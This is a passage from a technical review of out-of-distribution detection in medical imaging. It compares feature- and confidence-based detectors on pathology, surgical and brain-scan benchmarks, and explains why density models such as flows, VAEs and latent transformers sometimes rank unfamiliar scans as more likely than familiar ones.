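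The averages combine very different scores on individual test sets. ViM separates CT from MRI perfectly, but its AUROC on MIDOG's melanoma crops is 50.7%. Far-OOD images are sometimes harder to flag than near-OOD ones. On the surgical benchmark, ViM averages 81.1% for near-OOD and 55.3% for far-OOD, with 50.0% on bowel polyps. ODIN has the opposite pattern, with 83.5% on the polyps and 18.6% on robotic instruments.

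Much of the feature-based detectors' lead comes from the brain scans. Nearest neighbours beat the maximum softmax probability by 44 points on OASIS-3, but by less than 6 points on each of the other two benchmarks. The source of the scans may explain part of this. ViM's AUROC is 98.2% for strokes, 97.0% for large tumours and 97.6% for scans from the withheld scanner, which show the same two diagnoses as the training data. ViM can therefore detect a change of scanner about as well as it detects a large tumour. The stroke and tumour scans came from other collections, so they may differ from the training scans in equipment as well as disease.

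The ID test sets are also small and come from few sources. The 251 tissue crops come from five slides, and the 427 surgical frames from one operation. *CLASP* (2026), which tests a detector built on vision-language models, follows the same MIDOG protocol but holds out 513 ID crops.

On medium smoke, the AUROC is 23.8% for the maximum softmax probability, 24.0% for nearest neighbours and 38.3% for MDS, so all three tend to score smoky frames as more normal than clear ones. A likely reason is that the clear test frames all come from one operation that was not used in training, while the smoky test frames come from that operation and from the four that supplied the training frames. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that the smoke is often faint and away from the instrument, where it has little influence on the classifier. That could explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one well below it.

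For medium smoke, Gutbrod and colleagues' tables list 63.6% for ViM and 39.1% for the residual score. This contradicts their discussion, where they say that the energy term lowers ViM below the residual score.

### Why confidence fails on surgical frames

Confidence-based detectors rely on the classifier having lower confidence on unfamiliar images, but the PhaKIR classifier often has higher confidence on them. When it labels an ID frame "Grasper", an instrument for holding tissue, its mean confidence is 79%. The mean is 94% for frames given the same label in EndoSeg18, one of the near-OOD sets, which shows robotic instruments in pig kidney surgery. The nine detectors that use only the classifier's outputs average 33.7% AUROC on EndoSeg18, and the energy score reaches 14.4%.

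In a two-dimensional plot of the features, most EndoSeg18 frames lie near the Grasper frames. The classifier only had to learn to tell six instruments apart and to distinguish them from an empty scene. If a robotic tool has the features that distinguish a grasper from the other five instruments, the classifier gives the frame a high Grasper logit, however unusual the rest of the frame is.

Nearest neighbours also fail on these frames, with an AUROC of 40.9%, as expected if the frames lie close to a training cluster. But MDS reaches 94.8% and the residual score 95.5% on the same features. Unlike nearest neighbours, both are most sensitive to directions in which the training features hardly vary.

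Some of the confident answers are correct. The classifier gives images of bowel polyps higher "No-Instrument" scores than ID frames, and only ten of the 1,000 polyp images contain an instrument. The benchmark counts these images as far-OOD because they come from another field of medicine, so a confident and accurate "no instrument" counts as a detection failure. The brain-scan classifier's outputs for the "cognitively normal" class are almost the same for stroke patients as for ID patients. It was trained to detect Alzheimer's disease, and strokes don't necessarily resemble it.

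### Early layers and scanner differences

MDSEns weights its layers with a logistic regression fitted on both ID and OOD validation images. No other detector in the benchmark combines layers this way, and most use only the last features or the logits. Early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and a different scanner or stain changes these directly.

MIDOG makes it possible to separate the effect of the scanner from that of the tumour, because it divides the tissue into numbered domains by tumour type and source. Domains 5 and 7, neuroendocrine tumours and melanoma, have the same scanner, institute and staining protocol as the ID images. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

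| Domains | Tumour type | Scanner or stain | MDSEns | MDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1b and 1c | Same as ID | Different | 98.6 and 99.8 | 56.9 and 60.3 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6a and 6b | Different | Different | 99.0 to 99.7 | 61.0 to 68.9 |
| 5 and 7 | Different | Same as ID | 71.5 and 73.8 | 63.7 and 52.5 |

MDSEns flags a new scanner almost perfectly, whether or not the tumour changes. When only the tumour changes, its AUROC falls by more than 25 points. Gutbrod and colleagues draw the same conclusion from domain 5, and relate it to earlier evidence that simple intensity distributions can do as well as deep features. The result also fits Hong and colleagues' survey, which reports that Mahalanobis detectors tend to do well on contextual shifts and poorly on semantic ones. MDSEns still has the highest AUROC of the 24 detectors on domains 5 and 7, so the earlier layers may carry some information about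 the tumour type. Another possible reason is that the validation images used to set its weights included other slides of the same tumours.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tested how much the weights depend on those validation images. They fitted the weights with one OOD dataset at a time and tested the detector on all the others. Shallow layers got more weight for some MIDOG shifts, intermediate layers for some PhaKIR shifts and deeper layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for the same ImageNet classifier led to different weights. A hospital that tuned MDSEns on one kind of unsuitable image could therefore emphasise the wrong layers for another kind.

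Their own detector, PRISM, uses several layers without any OOD images:

1. It averages each layer's activations over the image, scales the resulting vector to length one, and joins the vectors from all the layers.
2. It finds the 512 main directions of variation in the joined vectors of the training images.
3. For a new image, it computes a Mahalanobis distance within those directions and the squared length of whatever lies outside them.
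4. It multiplies the two numbers to get the score.

On the published OpenMIBOOD classifiers, PRISM had an average AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 98.4% for MDSEns and 83.5% for MDS. These averages are higher than the near-OOD ones because they also include far-OOD images and plainly unrelated images, such as photographs and handwritten digits. PRISM closed about three-quarters of the gap between MDS and MDSEns, so most of that gap doesn't depend on having OOD images for tuning. Anthony and Kamnitsas also avoid a single set of weights, but they do it by dividing the network into sections by depth and running a separate Mahalanobis detector on each.

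### The reversed ranking on ImageNet

MDSEns ranks first on the medical benchmarks but close to last on near-OOD photographs, while SCALE and the energy score do far better on photographs. Gutbrod and colleagues summarise that feature-based detectors work better on medical images and output-based detectors on natural ones. This pattern is clearest for the Mahalanobis and residual scores. Nearest-neighbour detection also uses features, but its near-OOD average is almost the same on medical images and photographs, and on far-OOD photographs it scores 90.2%, compared with 85.2% for the maximum softmax probability.

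OpenMIBOOD offers a tentative explanation. Medical images vary less, with an average standard deviation in pixel intensity of 0.148 for MIDOG and 0.149 for PhaKIR, compared with 0.226 for ImageNet. Medical classifiers also have few classes. Both could make the training features more compact, which would make OOD images easier to detect by their distance from those features.

OpenMIBOOD's results barely support this. MIDOG and PhaKIR have nearly the same pixel spread, but MDS beats the maximum softmax probability by 7 points on one and 26 on the other. The gap is largest on OASIS-3, at 43 points, but those scans were normalised, so they have no comparable pixel figure. Having few classes isn't enough to give MDS an advantage either. Berger and colleagues' chest X-ray networks had only two, and the Mahalanobis distance did worse than the maximum softmax probability at detecting fractures.

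The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from a rerun on photographs. Krumpl and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the same architecture as in the earlier ImageNet test but with different trained weights. The near-OOD photographs came from the same two collections:

| Detector | Gutbrod and colleagues' network | Krumpl and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| MDS | 55.4 | 76.5 |
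| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 72.5 |
| Energy | 76.4 | 54.4 |

With the second network, the Mahalanobis distance does best and the energy score does worst, as on the medical images. The pixels and the number of classes are the same in both columns, so neither explains the change. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), the same three researchers compared 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they had been trained on ImageNet. They warn that comparisons which vary the architecture or the ID dataset confound the effect of training. The comparison between medical images and ImageNet has this problem because the medical classifiers were fine-tuned from pretrained weights, while the ImageNet classifier was not fine-tuned on a medical task.

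When Krumpl and colleagues test the parts of PRISM separately, medical images and ImageNet give different results. On the medical benchmarks, the part outside the main directions has an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 91.4% for the distance within them. On ImageNet, the distance within the main directions does better, with 89.9% compared with 76.4%. In these tests, medical OOD images differ from the training data more often along directions where the training images vary little.

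### Do these detectors answer the right question?

The Grasper example illustrates a more general objection by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, they argue that a better scoring formula can't fix detectors built on an ordinary classifier. The user wants to know whether an image came from a different distribution. A confidence score instead measures whether the classifier is unsure which of its labels to assign, and a feature distance measures whether the image has unusual features. These scores often give the right answer to the user's question, but nothing in the training ensures that they will.

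Classifiers can have low confidence on in-distribution (ID) images and high confidence on OOD ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so low confidence on them is reasonable even though they are ID. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD ones, confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of about 60%. OOD pictures of striped textures got confidence values indistinguishable from those of ID images.

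Feature distances have a different weakness, because a classifier is trained only to separate its own classes and may not learn features that don't help with that. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

To measure how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images. They call it an oracle, since a real detector has no access to the OOD images. The oracle still made errors on difficult photographs, and they treat these errors as irreducible. They then restricted the Mahalanobis detector to the directions that best separated a given OOD dataset from ImageNet. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best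 directions for one dataset made detection worse on others. Krumpl and colleagues found the same problem with layer weights.

Density models don't escape the objection, according to Li and colleagues. A density model estimates p(x), the density of ID images, but the ranking that best separates the two groups is

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

The numerator is unknown unless someone specifies the OOD images. In one example, ID values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A density model with the correct mean of 0 treats −2 and 2 as equally abnormal and has an AUROC of 85.5%. If the model's mean is wrongly set very far below zero, larger values always look more abnormal, and the AUROC rises to 92.1% even though the model fits the ID data worse.

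The paper also examines common remedies. Combining features with logits, as ViM does, helped on only some datasets. Training on outliers improved most detection results but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10 points. Larger models and more pretraining data also helped, and Li and colleagues recommend extensive pretraining to anyone who uses a classifier for detection. But the gains on near-OOD photographs came slowly, and the largest model they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still had an irreducible error of over 5%.

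"Irreducible" is too strong for what the oracle measures. The oracle is linear and uses only the last features before the logits, so a detector could do better with a nonlinear rule or earlier layers. On MIDOG, moving from the last features to several layers raised the near-OOD AUROC from 63.2% to 91.8%, but most of that gain came from scanner and stain differences. The objection is stronger on domains 5 and 7, where only the tumour type changes, and Li and colleagues consider it most serious for unseen classes.

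*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) offers a partial reply by arguing that some detection failures come from fixable mistakes in building the benchmark. In a test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6% because the model had been trained on the "OOD" class. After Balachandran removed that class and retrained the model, the AUROC was 91.1%. He suggests suspecting this mistake when a classifier given the OOD labels separates the groups almost perfectly but ordinary detectors do badly. Only one of 24 standard dataset pairs showed this pattern, and he attributes that case to intrinsic difficulty. Even in his corrected tests, a classifier given the OOD labels did better than any detector without them, so he sees his finding as complementing that of Li and colleagues.

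Li and colleagues and Gutbrod and colleagues also disagree about covariate shift. When images come from a different hospital, Li and colleagues would often prefer a classifier that keeps working to a detector that flags the change. Gutbrod and colleagues want the change flagged, so they would count MDSEns's near-perfect scores on new scanners as a success. Whether those flags would help a hospital depends on how often the classifier is wrong on the new scanner's images, but the F1 scores Gutbrod and colleagues report, between 73.7% and 81.9%, are for ID images only.

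## Density models of medical images: likelihood and reconstruction error

All 24 detectors in OpenMIBOOD need a trained diagnostic classifier, but a density model needs only the images. Training maximizes the density p(x) of the ID images. Because the density must integrate to one over all possible images, raising it for some images lowers it for others, so images unlike the training data should have low density. The score is the log density, which most papers call the log-likelihood, and a low score suggests that an image is OOD.

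### From an image to a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z = f(x) of the same length, called latents. The latents of the training images should follow a standard Gaussian, meaning independent values with mean 0 and variance 1. The likelihood comes from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

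Here p_Z is the Gaussian density of the latents. The matrix ∂f/∂x contains the rate at which each latent changes with each pixel, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales a small volume around x. For example, in one dimension, f(x) = 2x doubles every length. The density of x at zero is then 2 × 0.399 = 0.798, twice the Gaussian's peak, because the same probability occupies half the width.

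For an image with thousands of pixels, a general determinant would take too long to compute. Two common flows, RealNVP and Glow, avoid this with coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves some pixels unchanged and feeds them to a small network, which outputs a shift t and a log-scale s for each remaining pixel x. The layer replaces x with (x + t) · exp(s), and its log-determinant is the sum of the s values.

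A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder that attaches probabilities to its short code z and to the rebuilt image. Its exact likelihood would require an integral over all codes, so training maximises a lower bound instead:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The encoder maps each image x to a distribution over codes, q(z | x), and E is the average over codes drawn from it. The decoder gives p(x | z), the density of the image given a code, so the first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, this term is the negative squared reconstruction error, up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The second term, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q(z | x) is from the prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian.

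The plain autoencoders in the 2020 benchmark have only a reconstruction error, which isn't a likelihood because it isn't normalized over all possible images. A network that learned to copy every possible image would have a low error on all of them.

### House numbers beat the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured the likelihood it assigned to house numbers from SVHN. They report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower means more likely. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was on average about 3,300 bits higher than that of the new CIFAR-10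 photographs.

A VAE and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, also gave higher likelihoods to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, the kind of image they were trained on. Models trained on pictures of clothes likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods.

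Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained flows on CIFAR-10 and tested them against house numbers. The AUROC was 5.5% for Glow and 6.0% for RealNVP, far below the 50% expected by chance. Reversing the sign of the score would raise Glow's AUROC to 94.5%, but it would also lower the AUROC of a Glow trained on house numbers from 99.1% to 0.9%. Against celebrity faces, the CIFAR-10 Glow had an AUROC of 52.9%, which is near chance with either sign.

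A one-line model shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the ID data follow a unit Gaussian and the density model is perfect. Its log density in each dimension is

log p(x) = −½ log(2π) − x² / 2

For true samples, x² averages 1, so the last term averages −0.5. For inputs with the same mean but a variance of 0.25, it averages −0.125. The log-likelihood of these out-of-distribution inputs is therefore higher than that of true samples, on average by 0.375 nats (natural-log units) per dimension, or 1,152 nats over 3,072 dimensions.

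Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar result for a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image. SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have roughly the same mean colours, but the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels, so the approximation predicts a higher likelihood for the house numbers whatever weights the model has learned. They confirmed the effect by shifting pixels towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

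A pixel-level flow for medical scans might therefore prefer a washed-out or nearly blank scan to a good one.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity that covers more than variance. For ID images from P, OOD images from Q and a model p,

E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p) + H(Q) − H(P)

The left side should be positive. H is the entropy, which is lower for less varied data. In the Gaussian example, KL(Q ‖ p) is 0.318, KL(P ‖ p) is zero and the entropy difference is −0.693, so the left side is −0.375, as before. The distribution of OOD inputs differs from the model's, but its low entropy outweighs the KL term.

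When Kim and Yoon added slight Gaussian noise to the house-number images, the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from very low values to almost 100%. The digits hadn't changed, so the likelihood must have responded to the pixel noise. Their own detector adds more noise to images whose pretrained features look unfamiliar, and it works about as well when the flow receives only the noise.

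### Typical sets

A model can assign high density to a region where it rarely produces samples. For a unit Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions, the squared distance of a sample from the origin averages 10,000, so the log-density at the origin is about 5,000 nats higher than at a typical sample. But nearly all samples lie between 97 and 103 units from the origin, because the region near the origin has too little volume to hold much probability, even at high density. The inputs with a variance of 0.25 lie about 50 units from the origin, where the model almost never produces a sample.

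The region that holds nearly all the samples is the typical set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs outside it, whether their likelihood is too low or too high. For a batch of M images, they compute

T = | (1/M) Σ (−log p(xₘ)) − Ĥ |

where Ĥ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. They set the threshold by drawing many batches from held-out ID images.

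With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and 100% of batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of ID batches. It needs several images because real photographs vary so much in likelihood that the groups overlap. In the Gaussian example, a single input would be enough, since log-likelihoods vary by only about 70 nats around their mean. A hospital usually has to judge one scan at a time. Batches could help to spot a new scanner, but Kirichenko and colleagues object that real batches are rarely all ID or all OOD.

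Larger batches don't always help. When Glow was trained on celebrity faces, its likelihoods for CIFAR-10 photographs peaked at nearly the same value as its likelihoods for faces. The photographs had an even smaller T than new faces, so no threshold on T could reject the photographs and keep the faces.

### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues examined what the coupling layers learn. A large scale s raises the likelihood, but it also magnifies whatever remains of a pixel after the shift t, which the Gaussian term penalises. A large s therefore helps only if t cancels the pixel almost exactly, so the layer learns to predict some pixels from others.

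In the usual checkerboard arrangement, the neighbours of every hidden pixel are visible. A RealNVP trained on clothes predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, because a pixel surrounded by black is usually black in both kinds of image. The largest s values fell on backgrounds and other uniform patches, which explains why simple images receive such high likelihoods.

To remove the neighbouring pixels, Kirichenko and colleagues hid the top or bottom half of the image instead. The second layer still reconstructed its hidden half of a digit almost perfectly, which should be impossible for a network trained on clothes. It could do this because the first layer had encoded information about the hidden half in the visible half, and the second layer decoded it.

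They then restricted both shortcuts by adding a narrow bottleneck to the small networks. With a bottleneck of 10 or 50 values, the flow trained on clothes gave clothes much higher likelihoods than digits. For the flow trained on celebrity faces, the same change narrowed the gap, but house numbers still got slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

The failure also shows in the latents. The outlines of an OOD digit remain visible there, while true Gaussian noise has no outlines. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) use this in a detector that ignores the likelihood. They treat the thousands of latents from one image as a sample of numbers and check whether they are normally distributed and uncorrelated. They report better detection than with likelihood or typicality on photographs, faces and house numbers, and still describe the likelihoods of modern continuous flows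 as unreliable.

### Estimation error, and a limit on every detector

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject the typical-set account, which assumes that images of house numbers have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs but never appear in samples from it. They find it more plausible that the true density of such images is zero and the model's high estimate is wrong, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution even with unlimited samples.

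They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a sequence of 100 heads in 100 tosses is outside the typical set, yet it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one typical sequence with the all-heads sequence would keep the set the same size and slightly increase its total probability.

A model can fit the data well and still give OOD images a higher likelihood than ID images. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the ID distribution is uniform over a million images, and there are 10,000 OOD images. A model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the ID images and 1% evenly over the OOD images. Each ID image then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each OOD image has 0.01 / 10,000, or one in a million, so every OOD image is more likely than every ID image. But the average log-likelihood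 of the ID images is only 0.01 nats lower than under the true distribution, and 99% of the model's samples are still ID images.

Changing the model tests these accounts better than argument does. PixelCNN++, trained in the usual way on images of clothes, had an AUROC of 9.7% for distinguishing them from digits. When Zhang and colleagues also trained it to lower the likelihood of digits, the AUROC was 100%, while the average log-likelihood of clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. Two models that fit clothes almost equally well can therefore rank clothes and digits in opposite orders. The bias towards easily predicted pixels that Kirichenko and colleagues describe explains which order ordinary training tends to produce.

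This is evidence for estimation error on these image pairs, but doesn't prove it. The second model fit slightly worse, and Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether the true density of house numbers is zero. The Gaussian example also shows that even a perfect model can rank inputs in the wrong order when the two distributions overlap. The fix also didn't generalise to other images. After Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to reject house numbers, it gave celebrity faces likelihoods similar to those of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

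Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can beat chance on every possible shift, even with perfect knowledge of the ID distribution. The argument has three steps:

1. A detector reduces each image x to one score φ(x). Assume that different ID images can share a score, as they almost always can.
2. Build an OOD distribution that produces each score exactly as often as the ID distribution does. Among the images that share a score, make some more common and others rarer.
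3. The two distributions differ, but their scores don't. Any threshold flags the same share of both groups, so the AUROC is 50%.

For an isotropic two-dimensional Gaussian, the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Every point can therefore be moved onto a diagonal line through the centre, at its original distance, without changing any density value. Another detector could easily detect this change, but it would miss others. The theorem therefore means that developers have to specify which shifts a detector should catch, but it gives no reason to abandon detection. It also can't explain an AUROC of 6%, which is far worse than chance.

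### Brain MRI: a lesion or another scanner?

Some lesion detectors use a VAE trained only on healthy brains as a density model of healthy anatomy, and look for tumours where its reconstruction error is high. Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, studied how such detectors handle scans from a different source. They trained VAEs on T2-weighted MRI of 653 healthy people from the CamCAN dataset and tested them on BraTS, a dataset of brain tumour scans made with other scanners and settings.

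The table gives AUROCs in percent for separating each group of slices from healthy CamCAN slices. The ensemble score, WAIC, combines several models and lowers an image's score when the models assign it different likelihoods.

| Slices | Reconstruction error | VAE lower bound | Ensemble score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS T2, no tumour in the slice | 84 | 77 | 84 |
| BraTS T2, tumour | 92 | 89 | 98 |
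| BraTS T1, no tumour in the slice | 94 | 88 | 94 |
| BraTS T1, tumour | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| CamCAN, unaltered | 51 | 52 | 68 |
| CamCAN, artificial lesion | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A tumour-free T1 slice has a higher reconstruction error than a T2 slice with a tumour. A radiologist who took a high error as a sign of a lesion would often be mistaking a change of scanner or scan type for one. BraTS contains only patients with tumours, so some of its tumour-free slices may still show displaced tissue, but that can't explain the difference between T1 and T2.

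Heer and colleagues tested how well the scores separated tumour slices from healthy slices of both collections. Reconstruction error reached 72% on the T2 scans, while the ensemble score, the best at detecting BraTS slices in general, reached 62%. The ensemble score also reached 68% on unaltered CamCAN slices, where there should be nothing to detect, possibly because the models fitted their own training slices more closely. Matching the brightness histograms of the two collections, a common way to reduce scanner differences, raised the result for reconstruction error only from 72% to 74%.

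They also tried to separate the causes by the shape of the error. A tumour should concentrate the error in one place, while a scanner change should spread it over the brain. They measured this with a normalised entropy,

H = −Σ rⱼ log rⱼ / log n

where rⱼ is pixel j's share of the total error and n is the number of brain pixels. H is 0 if one pixel has all the error and 1 if every pixel has the same amount. On the T2 scans it reached 65%, less than the plain error.

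The perfect scores on handwritten digits are for far-OOD inputs, and even on these the KL term of the bound fails when used alone. Its AUROC was 0% on both digits and random noise, which means it scored them as more normal than practically any brain slice.

### Liver CT: reconstruction with a GAN

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones, but they provide no usable likelihood. Woodland, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *StyleGAN2-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Imaging*, therefore used reconstruction error to detect scans on which an automatic liver-outlining program was likely to fail. They trained StyleGAN2 on 153,945 slices from 3,234 abdominal CT scans of 456 patients, starting from weights learned on photographs of faces. For each new slice, they searched for the GAN input whose output was closest to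 it and measured the remaining difference.

| Test images | Wasserstein distance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 99 | 90 |
| Lung | 98 | 97 |
| Head and neck | 97 | 96 |
| Cervix | 91 | 78 |
| Liver with needles | 70 | 63 |
| Liver with ascites | 66 | 50 |

The table gives AUROCs in percent. With the Wasserstein distance, the AUROC is above 90% for all four sets of non-liver CT, but these are far-OOD images of other body regions. The last two rows are closer to the inputs that made an earlier outlining program fail. The result for ascites (fluid in the abdomen) comes from only three scans.

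Woodland and colleagues write that the GAN was "completely unable to reconstruct" needles and ascites, but that doesn't guarantee a high detector score. A needle covers few pixels, so its error is small when averaged over the whole body. The Wasserstein distance here compares only the distribution of grey values in the image and its reconstruction, ignoring where each value occurs. Much of the success on brains and lungs could come from their different mix of greys.

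A third measure, the structural similarity index, gave AUROCs as low as 2%. Unlike the other two, it included the black background around the body, which may have made brain slices look well reconstructed. The ID test slices came from the same pool of scans as the training slices, so the GAN may have been trained on their immediate neighbours, which would inflate every AUROC.

### Head CT: the likelihood of a compressed scan

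Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, returned to likelihoods but left the pixels behind. Their model screens 3D head CT scans for a program that outlines bleeding in the brain. It works in two stages:

1. An autoencoder compresses a scan of 176 × 208 × 176 points into a block of 11 × 13 × 11 codes, 1,573 in all. Each code is one of 256 entries in a learned codebook.
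2. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, reads the codes in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it. The likelihood of the scan is the product of these predictions, p(s) = Π p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁).

The training data for both stages were 687 head CT scans from a clinical trial. All of them showed bleeding, so a diseased brain is ID here. The test data were 47 scans from one hospital, corrupted copies of those scans, and ten far-OOD sets of MRI scans or scans of other organs. The AUROC was 100% for all ten far-OOD sets. The average log-likelihood was −5,803 for normal head CT, −7,288 for head MRI and −11,116 for liver CT.

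The networks that outline bleeds could not have done this screening themselves, because they marked bleeds in scans that contained no head, sometimes with as much confidence as when they were correct.

The corrupted copies are a fairer test because they come from the same hospital as the normal scans. The last column of the table shows how well one segmentation network's confidence separated real bleeds from false ones. Both columns are AUROCs in percent.

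| Corruption | Transformer likelihood | Confidence in bleeds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise: mild, moderate, strong | 49, 49, 98 | 87 |
| Flip: left–right, front–back, top–bottom | 55, 100, 100 | 86 |
| Missing slices: top, middle | 96, 100 | 86 |
| Changed background value | 100 | 52 |
| Skull removed | 100 | 58 |
| Brightness cut to 10% or 1% | 100 | 35 |

The likelihood works best where the network's confidence fails, so Graham and colleagues suggest using the two together. Most scans in which the networks marked many false bleeds had a log-likelihood below −7,000, so that threshold could filter them out. Graham and colleagues see little harm in missing mild noise and left–right flips, since the networks outlined bleeds well despite both. But if a file error flips a scan, the bleed appears on the wrong side of the head, even when its outline is accurate.

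This model flagged all the scans cut to 1% brightness, even though they are almost blank and pixel-level flows tend to give such images high likelihoods. Compression seems to be the reason. A transformer trained on the raw pixels of clothing pictures gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothes, while one trained on compressed codes gave the clothes higher likelihoods. Detection on CT scans also became much worse when each scan was encoded with eight times as many codes. The transformer is still necessary, because the autoencoder's reconstruction error was lower for some OOD scans than for normal heads. Other work moves the density model further from the pixels. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025), for example, fits a flow to a classifier's features.

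The way the scans were prepared may have made the far-OOD task easier. Graham and colleagues aligned every head CT to a standard brain template, but only resampled the scans of other organs and cropped or padded them to size. Resampling can leave blur that a detector picks up. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for faces against CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 99.9% to 50.2% when its developers shrank the larger images instead of enlarging the smaller ones. The near-OOD scans avoid this problem, but they are all ordinary scans that were artificially corrupted, and none shows a disease that was missing from the training data.

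## Pathology classifiers started from scratch, from ImageNet and from pathology images

Cao, Wollek, Gutbrod and their colleagues never trained their classifiers from scratch, so their results don't show what pretraining contributes to detection. One 2019 paper found that pretraining improved OOD detection on photographs, but another from the same year found that it hardly improved diagnosis from medical images.

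### Photographs and diagnoses

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, trained networks on small photographs, starting from either random weights or weights learned on a shrunken version of ImageNet. They fine-tuned every layer of the pretrained networks and used the maximum softmax probability as the detector. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, pretraining raised the average AUROC over eight OOD sets from 91.5% to 94.5%, and it helped on all eight. With Tiny ImageNet as the ID data, the average rose only from 71.8% to 73.9%. Tiny ImageNet contains 200 ImageNet classes, which they had removed from the pretraining data.

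The Tiny ImageNet average combines gains and losses. The AUROCs, in percent, are:

| OOD images | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 67.4 |
| Two-valued noise | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| Textures | 68.7 | 72.4 |
| House numbers | 86.6 | 89.1 |
| Blobs | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Places | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Rooms and buildings | 73.2 | 71.6 |
| Other ImageNet classes | 72.7 | 71.7 |

Pretraining made results worse on half of the sets, including all three sets of ordinary photographs of scenes and objects. Without the Gaussian noise, the average is 75.0% from scratch and 74.8% with pretraining. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, pretraining raised the average by almost 14 points, but most of that gain also came from the noise. On the other six sets, the average rose by less than 3 points.

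Hendrycks and colleagues argue that pretraining improves a network's uncertainty estimates even when it leaves accuracy unchanged, but they give no accuracies for the networks in these OOD tests. In another experiment, on a mildly unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, pretraining cut the classification error from 15.8% to 7.2%. The pretrained networks may therefore have been better classifiers in the OOD tests too.

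In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) measured how ImageNet pretraining affects diagnosis from medical images, rather than OOD detection. They trained networks on about 200,000 retinal photographs to recognise diabetic retinopathy severe enough to need a specialist. Starting from ImageNet weights raised the diagnostic AUROC of a ResNet-50, a standard image network, from 96.4% to 96.7%, and made practically no difference to four much smaller networks. On CheXpert chest X-rays, it helped with some findings and hurt with others. With only 5,000 retinal photographs, ImageNet weights helped more, but mainly for the ResNet-50, whose AUROC rose from 92.2% to 94.6%.

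Two networks can diagnose equally well with different features. Raghu and colleagues compared networks' features with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of two layers' outputs that correlate most strongly over the same images. In the large networks, the upper layers of two randomly started networks resembled each other more than those of a network started from ImageNet. A feature-based detector could therefore behave differently on the two kinds of network.

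### Hiding tissue types from the classifier

In *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024) varied the starting weights and measured detection on two public collections of stained tissue images. BreakHis covers eight types of breast tumour, four benign and four malignant. NCT-CRC covers nine types of tissue from the colon and rectum, including tumour, muscle, mucus and fat.

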